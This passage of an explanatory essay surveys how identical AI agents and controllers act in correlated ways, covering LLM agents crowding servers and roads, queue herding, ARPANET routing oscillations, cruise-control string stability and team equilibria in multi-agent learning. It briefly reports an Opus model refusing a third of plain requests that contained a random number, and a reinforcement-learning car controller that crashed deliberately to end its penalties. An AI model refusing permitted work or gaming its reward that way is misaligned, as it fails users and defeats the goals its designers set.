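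### The same numbers in different groups

If identical inputs cause the crowding, different inputs should reduce it. Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers between 0 and 1 and put one of them in each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in another they received nine different numbers. Each number appeared in nine prompts in both conditions, so the full set of prompts was the same and only the grouping changed. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

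| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they did not. Counting only these choices would not reveal that the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs each. In an earlier run, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose B in two thirds of cases when it was higher. A shared number therefore leads most of the group to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups that shared a number, every agent chose A. In the other seven, most agents chose B, and those groups completed only two to four jobs.

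Private numbers help only agents that use them. Haiku ignored its number until the researchers added an explicit rule, which sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, slightly above the ceiling because of the particular numbers drawn. Luna did not improve under the rule. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

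A month earlier, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had isolated the correlation more directly. Four copies of a model each decided whether to take part in a task, and the group's loss was (f − ⅓)², where f is the fraction that took part. If each copy takes part with probability ⅓, the formula above gives a loss of 0.056 when they choose independently and 0.222 when they all make the same choice. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of random digits like those software attaches to records.

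When each agent had a private identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses of 0.041 to 0.051. When the four agents shared an identifier, the average rate of taking part stayed the same, but about nine groups in ten were unanimous and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. The loss would have been only 0.111 if no agent had ever taken part. Both models behaved as if they treated the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the range.

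Instructing the agents to choose "at random and independently of the other agents" did not stop them from acting alike. When they shared an identifier, 61 per cent of Sol's groups and 69 per cent of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent a distinct identifier isn't always enough either. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers made in the same millisecond share their leading digits. These digits currently correspond to a low value, and over 90 per cent of the agents took part instead of a third. By contrast, when the researchers gave each agent a private number labelled as random, the models took part exactly when it was below ⅓, in all 768 answers.

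Using different models may not stop the agents in a fleet from reacting alike. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same identifiers to Sol and Gemini models, which come from different companies, the models' choices agreed in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with the 53 per cent expected if the choices were independent. They did not test mixed groups, but the comparison suggests that such groups could also act alike.

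### One warning on two roads

The agents in the server experiment made one decision and could not learn from a bad result. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads every morning for 60 simulated days. If n of N drivers use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, which is both the equilibrium and the best possible average, so selfish drivers would have no externality to correct.

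Each agent knew its own roads and travel times for the past five days. The researchers varied only the message sent to all agents each morning.

| Morning message | Mean travel time (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Swung between the roads, less and less widely |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 | Stayed close to an even split |
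| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | About 96 per cent stayed on one road |

If fifty drivers each decided by coin toss, their average time would be 60.8 minutes. With the tip alone, the average was close to that, and adding one sentence raised it by about half an hour.

The warning is self-defeating, as a shared forecast is in the El Farol problem. Each agent expects the others to follow the tip, so it avoids the recommended road. The road therefore stays nearly empty, and the next morning's message recommends it again. In one run, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its choice.

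With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take only 26.4 minutes, saving 69. This state is therefore far from a Nash equilibrium, and selfish drivers would have spread out. None of the ten groups did, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning lowered the average only to 86 minutes.

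The prompts may have made the effect stronger. In every condition, they included an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information, which encourages an agent to try to outguess the others.

Average trips were shorter when only some agents in a group were warned than when all were, even though every agent ran the same model. In groups of 20, the researchers warned some agents and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. When only a few agents were warned, they avoided the road the others favoured, which brought the group closer to an even split.

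Other models also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but their travel times rose less. The average increased by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model locked onto one road. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.4 mini's travel time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75, but GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road even when it received only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes.

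The format of a message can affect whether identical agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read a description of the others' positions and then moved forward, moved back or stayed. When the agents influenced one another strongly, GPT groups synchronized if they received numerical summaries but not if they received histograms. Claude groups did the opposite. A developer who tests a fleet with one message format therefore learns little about how it will behave with another.

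### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play the road game in twelve groups of 20. Six groups received yesterday's travel times, and six received the tip with the warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as 20 drivers choosing by coin toss.

Some people followed the recommendation nearly every day and others nearly always avoided it, rather than each choosing at random, and they kept these habits from the first half of the game to the second. The agents' tendencies differed only about as much as they would if every agent had chosen at random with the same probability. Stable differences between people plausibly explain their even split, though the experiment did not isolate them as the cause.

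A further 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip with the warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Human travel time (minutes) | Agent travel time (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. When they were a minority of five, they did so 91 per cent of the time, and their trips took about half as long as the agents'. They didn't need to understand the agents' policy to do this. They tended to keep a road after a fast day and leave it after a slow one, and they gave poor estimates when the researchers asked how many of the drivers were agents.

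Groups made up only of agents averaged about 96 minutes, so including people removed part of the delay. Nearly all of the remaining delay fell on the agents. If real agents behaved like this on behalf of clients, people who delegated their choices would lose more time than those who didn't.

### Agents with thousands of options

With only two options, some crowding is unavoidable, but copies also collide when they could choose almost anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act the same where people would act differently. When 30 agents started work on a shared video game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The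 Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to one another first.

In the most dramatic case, agents were queuing for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

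The queue is weaker evidence about conformity than the branch names are. Asking more often helps one agent and slows down the rest, so a group of very different programs might also have flooded the system. In that case the main problem would be that each agent ignores the delay it causes the others, and similarity would only have made the flood more sudden. Anthropic also expects real-world agents to vary more than the ones in these experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run the same model.

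Ballestero and colleagues put twelve open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 16 language models and 301 people. With no reward for matching or differing, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for two people. When only different answers earned a reward, the rate fell to 27 per cent for the models and 4 per cent for people. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies of the same model frequently picked the same obscure thing.

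The models varied widely in how often their copies agreed when they should have differed. The rate was 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Sampling the models' output more randomly reduced agreement, but it also made the copies worse at matching when they should have matched. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

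Newer models may do better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each agent that it was playing with copies of itself. Most models did well in two-player games that reward matching. In games that reward differing, several openly available models, such as Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium result and −1 is the worst possible. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, perhaps because the copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which could be enough to tell them apart. The researchers did not test the commercial models in larger teams, where most of the other models fell below the equilibrium result.

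### When everyone runs the better model

A company may accept some conformity if its model is better than its rivals'. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) examines how long that advantage lasts as more players adopt the model. Eleven agents played the minority game for 100 rounds, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

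A single Pro agent earned 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents. This advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents earned 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents.

A simple model predicts the turning point. Suppose each weaker agent leans towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent detects the lean and chooses the other side with probability q. If a fraction f of the agents are strong, the average pull towards the favoured side is

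2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

The strong agents win while this is positive, because they are then on the less crowded side. It reaches zero at f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1). Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts f* at 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven. A more reliable model has a higher q, which lowers f*.

The experiment is a small pilot with one to three runs for each mixture, and the lone Pro agent's advantage is within the noise. The loss at six Pro agents does not show that Pro had detected any lean, because six agents out of eleven are a majority on whichever side they gather, and any rule they shared would have made them lose.

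In the pilot, a small correlation between agents was enough to do harm. In groups of eleven Pro agents, the correlation between two agents' choices was only 0.16, but the variance in attendance was 2.6 times what it would have been if each agent had tossed a coin. This matches the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ for n agents with correlation ρ. With the same correlation, a fleet of 1,000 would have about 160 times the variance of coin tosses.

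Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number. The correlation fell in two of the three mixtures where they could measure it, but the Pro agents did not regain their advantage. Few of the choices followed the number. Even when agents randomise properly, a fixed amount of randomness only postpones the turning point. To stay ahead, the strong agents would have to randomise more as their share grew, until they hardly used their better judgement.

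### Seven devices tossing coins

Identical agents need not do badly. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven devices, such as electric cars at charging points, competing for a resource that only C of them can use at once. An overload occurs when more than C devices try to use it. In the simplest fleet, the devices are identical and each tries independently with probability C/7. The other fleets add learning, a variety of language models, or both, and the most elaborate one also lets devices form groups.

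When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the devices, identical devices that decided by coin toss had the fewest overloads. Identical devices that learned had the most, because learning drew them into herds of up to seven. Fleets whose devices used different models fell in between. When there was room for more than about 60 per cent of the devices, the order changed, and diverse learning fleets had almost no overloads.

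In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), Mori and Johnson put larger commercial models into a similar game, and the more capable ones caused more overloads. Chong and colleagues point out that each group had only three or four agents and that the prompts varied along with model size.

Johnson's comparison favors the coin-tossing fleet. That fleet's results are calculated without a language model, using an access probability of C/7, where C is the capacity. The other devices are not given the capacity. They also run very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which Johnson considers realistic for cheap devices without a reliable internet connection.

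The devices' built-in probability of trying may explain much of the result. With room for only one device, seven devices that each try independently with probability 1/7 cause an overload 26 per cent of the time. Johnson's most elaborate fleet caused one 91.5 per cent of the time, but seven devices that each tried independently with probability ½ would do so 94 per cent of the time. In the fleets that combine learning with different models, some devices follow their model's forecast and others do the opposite. These tendencies balance at the start, so the devices try about half the time whatever the capacity.

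The same arithmetic could explain the reversal when room is plentiful. With room for five, devices that try half the time overload the resource on 6 per cent of occasions, compared with 36 per cent for devices that try with probability 5/7. The more cautious devices also leave more capacity unused, which counting overloads does not measure. Johnson's results therefore support the narrow claim that identical devices can share a scarce resource well if they choose independently and their probabilities suit the capacity. The results are weak evidence that variety itself is harmful.

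The regrouped numbers are better evidence that correlated action causes the losses. Sol's code, its prompts and its overall rate of choosing each server were the same in both conditions, and only the groups whose agents acted together lost the extra jobs. Identical code alone need not cause harm, even in a large fleet. If 1,000 copies each toss their own fair coin to choose between two roads, the share on either road typically differs from half by about 1.6 percentage points, whereas the difference is always 50 points if they all follow one shared coin toss.

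## Controllers that work alone and destabilise one another

Agents that all react to their last collective mistake may never settle. Nearly all the language-model drivers who received no morning message changed roads every day, so the jam moved with them. In a feedback loop like this, an agent's action changes what it observes next, which shapes its next action. Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the agents react, how old their information is and how many react at once.

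Suppose that several identical pumps keep a tank at a set level. Once a minute, each pump measures the error e, the amount of water missing, and supplies a fraction k of it. If there is too much water, e is negative and the pump removes some. With N pumps, the error a minute later is

e′ = (1 − Nk)e.

A single pump with k = 1 corrects any error in one minute, the best possible result for a pump on its own. Two such pumps each supply all of the missing water, so a shortage of ten litres becomes an excess of ten, then a shortage again, and so on forever. With three pumps, the error doubles every minute. With N pumps, the level settles only if Nk is below 2. If the readings are a minute old, Nk must be below 1, and even one pump with k = 1 makes the level swing forever. The pumps all serve the same goal, so the swings don't come from a conflict of interest.

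### Old news about queues

This problem arises in computer networks when many clients share a group of servers. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models it with a notice board that lists the number of tasks waiting at each server. Tasks arrive at random, and each task's server is chosen without knowledge of where the others are going. The board is correct at each update and then stays unchanged for a time T, measured in units of the average task length.

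Joining the shortest queue works very well when the board is always current, but if the board is even slightly out of date, this rule can do worse than picking a server at random, especially when the servers are busy. Suppose 100 servers are at 90 per cent load, so that 90 tasks arrive per unit of time, and ten servers have no queue when the board updates. Until the next update, every new task goes to one of those ten. Each receives nine tasks per unit of time and can finish only one, while the other 90 servers run out of work. The next update sends new tasks to the servers that have emptied. Mitzenmacher compares this to a supermarket that announces a newly opened checkout, which soon has the longest queue.

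A better rule is for each task to look up a few servers at random and join the shortest queue among those. If a fraction b of the servers show an empty queue and λ tasks arrive per server, a task that looks up d servers will find at least one empty queue with probability 1 − (1 − b)ᵈ. Each server listed as empty therefore receives

λ[1 − (1 − b)ᵈ]/b

tasks per unit of time, which is never more than dλ. In the example, that is 1.7 tasks if each newcomer looks up two servers and 2.4 if it looks up three, compared with nine if it reads the whole board. Looking up fewer servers limits how strongly the crowd can react to the same old news.

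In Mitzenmacher's simulations, looking up two servers beat the other rules, including looking up three, over a wide range of update times, with both eight and 100 servers. A blind choice did better only when the information on the board was very old.

The age of the information mattered less than whether all tasks had information of the same age. Mitzenmacher also simulated a board that was always exactly T behind, and tasks that chose the shortest queue herded as before. When each task received the board's information with its own random delay, averaging T, all the rules did far better. Tasks that arrived together had different information about the queues and went to different servers, much as the language-model agents did when each had its own random number.

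Another repair, possible if all tasks pass through one place, is to add each task to the board when it is sent to a server, so that the board shows a longer queue there for the next task. With long gaps between updates, this did better than looking up two servers. A web system called TranSend used essentially this method after its developers noticed "rapid oscillations in queue lengths".

Looking up two servers works well when all clients do it, but a selfish client would not keep to that rule. Just after an update, a server listed as empty really is empty and will get fewer than two tasks per unit of time, so a client that read the whole board and went straight there would expect a shorter wait. If every client did this, they would again crowd onto the servers listed as empty.

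Faster networks haven't removed the problem, because decisions have become faster too. According to *PSP* (2026), switches in large data centres often choose a path using queue lengths that are several or even tens of microseconds old, which is enough to cause herding and growing oscillations. Even up-to-date information doesn't help if several dispatchers use it separately, because they all send their next task to the same shortest queue. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) reports much better performance when each dispatcher relies on its own, less accurate estimates.

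### How the ARPANET flooded one link and then the other

The ARPANET, the US research network that grew into the internet, had such oscillations for years. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the fault and the repair. From May 1979, each node measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported the average to all the other nodes. Every node then sent its packets by the route with the smallest total delay.

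This worked well in light traffic, when the delay on a link hardly depended on how many packets used it. Khanna and Zinky explain what happened in heavy traffic, using the example of two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. If most routes use A, packets queue there and its reported delay rises. All the nodes receive the new delay and switch to B at almost the same time. B's reported delay then rises while A's falls, so the traffic moves back. At any moment, half of the capacity between the regions is wasted.

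The swings were large because the nodes reacted strongly. Khanna and Zinky modelled the ARPANET using its own layout and peak traffic, and measured a link's cost in hops, where one hop is the cost of an ordinary idle link. In their model, an average link with traffic at three quarters of its capacity reported a cost of four hops, which made the nodes route over 90 per cent of its traffic elsewhere. The link then looked nearly idle, so the nodes sent the traffic back.

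In July 1987, engineers reduced the equivalent of the pumps' k by changing how a link's delay translated into its reported cost. The cost of a typical link stayed constant until traffic reached half the link's capacity, and it could not exceed three hops. Each update also took earlier measurements into account and could change the cost by only a little over half a hop. At three quarters of its capacity, the average link had a reported cost of two hops and lost less than 30 per cent of its traffic. A newly opened link started at its highest cost so that traffic would move onto it gradually.

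Making the ARPANET nodes react at different times, which helped in Mitzenmacher's model, would have been difficult. Packets carried only their destination, and each node chose the next link itself, so nodes with different cost tables might have sent a packet in a loop.

Between May and August 1987, the average round trip at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, and the network dropped far fewer packets while carrying 13 per cent more traffic. This was not a controlled experiment, and some of the gain came because the shortest possible routes between the communicating nodes were 18 per cent shorter in August. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of it to the new costs.

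The new link costs reduced the swings between A and B and also corrected an externality. With two equal links, an even split is an equilibrium, so selfishness didn't cause the swings, and weaker reactions were enough to stop them. Elsewhere in the network, the new costs corrected an externality by sending some packets on slightly longer routes so that the rest could use a crowded link. The improvement from 635 to 339 milliseconds doesn't show how much each change contributed.

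### Braking that grows from car to car

In a line of cars, an overreaction grows from one car to the next. If the leader slows briefly, the car behind notices late and has to brake harder. It must also drive more slowly than the leader for a while to restore its gap. The third car then reacts to this larger dip in speed. Far enough back, drivers may stop in a jam with no visible cause.

A line of cars is string stable if disturbances at the front have shrunk by the time they reach the back. Engineers treat a change in the leader's speed as a sum of oscillations at different frequencies. G(ω) is the size of a follower's oscillation at frequency ω divided by that of the car ahead. After n identical cars, the original oscillation is multiplied by G(ω)ⁿ. It stays bounded in a line of any length only if G(ω) ≤ 1 at every frequency.

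Suppose each car amplifies some oscillation by 10 per cent. A passenger in the first following car would hardly notice. After 20 cars, the oscillation has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so a dip of 3 miles per hour at the front has become a dip of about 20 miles per hour. If each car instead reduced the oscillation by 10 per cent, only 12 per cent of it would remain.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, applied this test to cars on sale. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and slows the car to keep its distance from traffic ahead. The researchers approximated each system by the rule

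acceleration = k₁(gap − η − t·own speed) + k₂(speed of car ahead − own speed),

where η is the gap at standstill, t is the time gap that the system tries to keep, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts. Its readings of the gap and of the other car's speed are τ seconds old. For this rule, G(ω) ≤ 1 at every frequency exactly when

k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2 + 2τ(k₁t + k₂).

A longer time gap makes the condition easier to meet, and a longer sensor delay makes it harder.

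They tested seven 2018 models from two makes, each at its shortest and longest following distance, over more than 1,200 miles. All were string unstable at both settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition is between 0.3 and 0.9 in every case, far below the 2 needed even with no sensor delay, so faster sensors alone would not have made these systems stable. One model had a target time gap of 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting, and would have needed about 3.5 seconds to be stable with its other values unchanged.

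Seven cars of that model then followed a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked more than the one in front, and the slowdown grew by an average of about 23 per cent per car. The last car slowed by about 25 miles per hour, fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control and handed control back to the driver. A simulation based on tests with two cars had predicted that it would slow by only 21 miles per hour.

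Cruise control may still be better than human drivers, who also cause jams of this kind, but Gunter and colleagues did not compare the two. A string-unstable system also doesn't amplify every disturbance. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that, for a 2015 electric car, lines of moderate length could damp some disturbances but not others.

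### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Automated cars could also absorb traffic waves instead of amplifying them. The CIRCLES research consortium tried this in November 2022 with about 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, in what was then the largest test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for that test, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. The car keeps a larger gap than a human driver would. When the traffic ahead slows, it can use up some of the gap instead of braking hard, so the cars behind it brake less too.

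In the training simulation, one automated car followed a speed profile recorded on the highway, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The researchers had to change the reward several times. The table gives the simulation results, with fuel economy in miles per gallon.

| What the reward covered | Result |
|---|---|
| The car's own fuel use and acceleration | Huge gaps, and deliberate crashes that ended the penalties |
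| The same, with a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large | More crashes; some cars saved fuel, but traffic as a whole did not |
| Fuel use of the car and the 24 behind it | Fuel economy up 27% for the car and 20% for all |
| The same, with a small penalty for large gaps | Up 27% for the car and 23% for all |

The crashes were a fault in the reward, since they would be a bad result even for a single car. The second row shows a different failure, in which a car met its own goal but the drivers behind it gained nothing. Including those drivers in the reward seems to have solved this, but the third version also had a longer planning horizon and a record of the leader's earlier speeds, which may explain part of the improvement.

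The version used on the road adjusted the speed and gap settings of a car's ordinary cruise control. Most of the fleet used it on Wednesday and Thursday of the test week, and 100 Nissans used it on Friday. Other cars in the trial ran different controllers, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes the trial as a test of various algorithms. Roadside cameras tracked nearly all traffic on a 4.2-mile stretch, recording about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning.

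Cars close behind a test car drove more evenly than those farther back. On the Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 10.2 for cars up to 300 metres behind a test car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. Estimated fuel use was also lower for the closer cars.

None of this measures how much the fleet changed the traffic, because the researchers could not know how the same mornings would have gone without it. Traffic differed too much between days for a direct comparison, and the only weekday with no automated cars also had bad weather. The fuel result is weaker still because cars close behind a test car drove more slowly on average, and a slower car may burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. The fuel figures also came from models, not measurements in the passing cars, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models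 with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that the trial's energy results depend heavily on the accuracy of those models. The 9 per cent improvement in fuel economy that Jang and colleagues report comes from a simulation in which 4 per cent of cars used the controller.

The trial also provides little evidence about larger fleets, since only about 1 per cent of the recorded data came from the test cars. In another simulation, ten automated cars drove in a line of 200, each followed by 19 human drivers. Speeds varied less behind each successive automated car, and fuel economy rose by 12.7 per cent across the whole line. Here the copies helped one another, but they made up only 5 per cent of the traffic. More recent work may use even fewer automated cars. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) tests a learned controller for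 damping traffic waves in a single car, third in line among human drivers.

A test with one automated car can in principle be enough to establish string stability. If the car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency, a line of any number of copies is stable too, because the gains multiply. A developer has to measure that gain directly, because it can't reliably be judged from how comfortable the ride is.

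This reasoning fails if the cars affect one another in other ways. The Nashville cars didn't communicate directly, but they all received target speeds from a central server, which used traffic data about three minutes old. The fleet made up 1 per cent of the traffic, so it could hardly change the speeds in the server's next data. If most cars on the highway followed the same advice, their reactions would feed back into it, a loop that no test with one car could reveal. The ARPANET's traffic fed back into its link costs in the same way.

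### Two robots in a corridor

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step back. Identical robots can do this indefinitely. Suppose two robots approach head-on and each can move to its own right, at sideways speeds a and b. They pass safely if a + b is at least u. Each prefers to go straight and assumes the other will keep its present speed. The first robot chooses a = u − b, or zero if b is already enough, and the second chooses b by the same rule.

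At first neither robot moves sideways, so both choose u. They are now moving apart at twice the necessary speed. Since the other's speed is enough by itself, each returns to zero, and the cycle repeats. This is the same behaviour as the two pumps with k = 1. Each robot's response would be perfect if the other kept its speed. Any pair of speeds that adds up to u is an equilibrium, but two identical robots that start alike and react at the same moment overshoot all of these equilibria.

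In 2008 the computer scientists Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha proposed a repair called reciprocal velocity obstacles. An ordinary velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead a robot into a collision if the other robot kept its current velocity. In the reciprocal version, each robot moves only halfway from its present velocity to one outside that set, on the assumption that the other will do the same. In the corridor, the first robot's new speed is

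a′ = (a + u − b)/2,

and the second's is b′ = (b + u − a)/2. These add up to exactly u, whatever the starting speeds. Putting a′ and b′ back into the formulas gives the same speeds again, so neither robot turns back. From a standing start, each moves aside at u/2.

The method depends on the other robot also moving aside. If it never does, the first robot makes up only half of the remaining shortfall at each update, reaching u/2, then ¾u, then ⅞u, which may be too slow at close range. Both robots must also turn the same way, each to its own right or each to its own left. If they are slightly off-centre, the smaller correction is in the same direction for both. If they meet exactly head-on, they need a convention, such as always keeping right.

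### One climbs and the other descends

When two airliners approach each other at the same height, one has to climb and the other descend. If both climb equally, they stay at the same height. A single policy that gives both pilots the same answer therefore fails, even if that answer would work well for one aircraft meeting another that flies straight on.

The standard system on large airliners, TCAS, therefore coordinates the choice by radio. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, if a collision threatens, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The first aircraft to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses. Every address is unique, so this rule breaks the tie even between identical systems. The addresses serve the same purpose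 as the serial numbers that could have divided the ten robots between two chargers.

TCAS coordination works only if both crews follow it. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to climb and the crew of a Boeing cargo jet to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these instructions, had told the Tupolev crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

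Engineers built the address rule into TCAS in advance. Agents that learn to avoid each other by trial and error have to discover such a rule during training, and they may settle on a worse one.

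## How training settles on a poor joint policy

Two robots that have learned to pass each other on the left may keep doing so even if passing on the right would be quicker for both, because a robot that changed sides alone would cause a collision. This can happen even when both robots always receive the same reward (a common payoff), so it does not depend on selfishness.

Economists call a group with a common payoff a team. A team's set of policies is a person-by-person optimum if no member can raise the payoff by changing policy alone, although several members might raise it by changing together. Because the payoff is shared, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The best joint policy is always a person-by-person optimum, but a team may have many others, some of them far worse.

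### A better plan that neither robot will try

Suppose two warehouse robots can each follow an old traffic plan, 0, or a new one, 1. If both use the new plan, they save K seconds per trip. If they use different plans, they block each other and lose P seconds. Both receive the same reward.

| | Robot B uses plan 0 | Robot B uses plan 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A uses plan 0 | 0 | −P |
| Robot A uses plan 1 | −P | K |

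When both robots use the old plan, they are at a person-by-person optimum, because a robot that switches alone lowers the reward from 0 to −P. Switching together would raise the reward to K.

Let q be the probability that a robot's partner uses the new plan. The robot's expected reward is then

old plan: −qP

new plan: qK − (1 − q)P

and the new plan is better only if q is above P/(K + 2P). With K = 10 and P = 40, the threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44.

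A learner usually tries a random action now and then, in case it is better. If the partner prefers the old plan and picks at random on one trip in ten, it uses the new plan on 5 per cent of trips. The new plan then earns the learner an average of −37.5 and the old one −2, so the learner goes back to the old plan. Its partner does the same for the same reason. The learner would find the new plan better only if its partner picked at random on almost nine trips in ten.

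The threshold is always below ½, so two robots that start by choosing between the plans with equal probability will usually find the new one. While they choose this way, the new plan earns them −15 on average, compared with −20 for the old one. Chance can still mislead them, because after a single trial of each plan the new one looks worse a quarter of the time. But robots mainly get stuck on the old plan when they already have a habit of using it, perhaps because they trained before the new plan existed.

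When each agent has three actions, training can settle on a poor joint policy even from a random start. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example called the Climb Game, in which both agents receive the reward shown.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
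| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Action 3 has the best average reward for both agents against a partner that chooses at random, so they start there and earn 5. A then switches to action 2, which raises the reward to 6, and B does the same, which raises it to 7. They stop there because if either agent switched to action 1 alone, the reward would fall to −30, although it would rise to 11 if both switched together.

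### Why small steps miss the joint gain

The ten unselfish charger robots shared a locally optimal policy, meaning that no slightly different shared policy did better. Emmons and colleagues proved that if agents are interchangeable and have a common payoff, every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, so none of the robots could improve the result alone. Most training methods adjust a policy in small steps, so a locally optimal policy is usually the best they can reach.

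The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose one of the n agents could raise the common payoff by D if it switched to some action a.
2. Let every agent keep the old policy but, with a small probability ε, play a instead. This is a new shared policy, very close to the old one.
3. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about nε. The agents are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one it is, and the payoff rises by D.
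4. The chance that two or more switch is at most n²ε²/2. The payoff may then fall, but by no more than some fixed amount L.
5. The overall change is therefore at least about nεD − n²ε²L/2. This is positive if ε is small enough, so the old policy was not locally optimal after all.

The same arithmetic explains how training misses the new traffic plan. If both robots use it with probability p, the expected reward is

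p²(K + 2P) − 2pP.

The first term is the benefit of both robots switching, and the second is the loss from only one switching. The first term contains p², so it is negligible when p is small. Training drives p to 0 if p starts below P/(K + 2P) and to 1 if it starts above.

If a fleet has stopped improving, the theorem implies that retraining one copy alone won't help and that at least two copies must change together. Even if each agent's reward differs from the common payoff by up to ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε by changing alone. But the theorem doesn't limit how much better another policy might be, since K can be arbitrarily large. The proof also requires that an agent can shift a tiny probability onto any single action, so it doesn't cover a policy that draws a steering angle from a bell curve.

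### When the copies could improve by becoming different

The two warehouse robots need a large joint change to escape the old plan. When the shared policy randomises, a small joint change is often enough, provided that the agents can change in different directions. Emmons and colleagues proved that such changes can improve a locally optimal shared policy if and only if it randomises. The result does not cover certain degenerate games, such as those where randomising does not affect the payoff.

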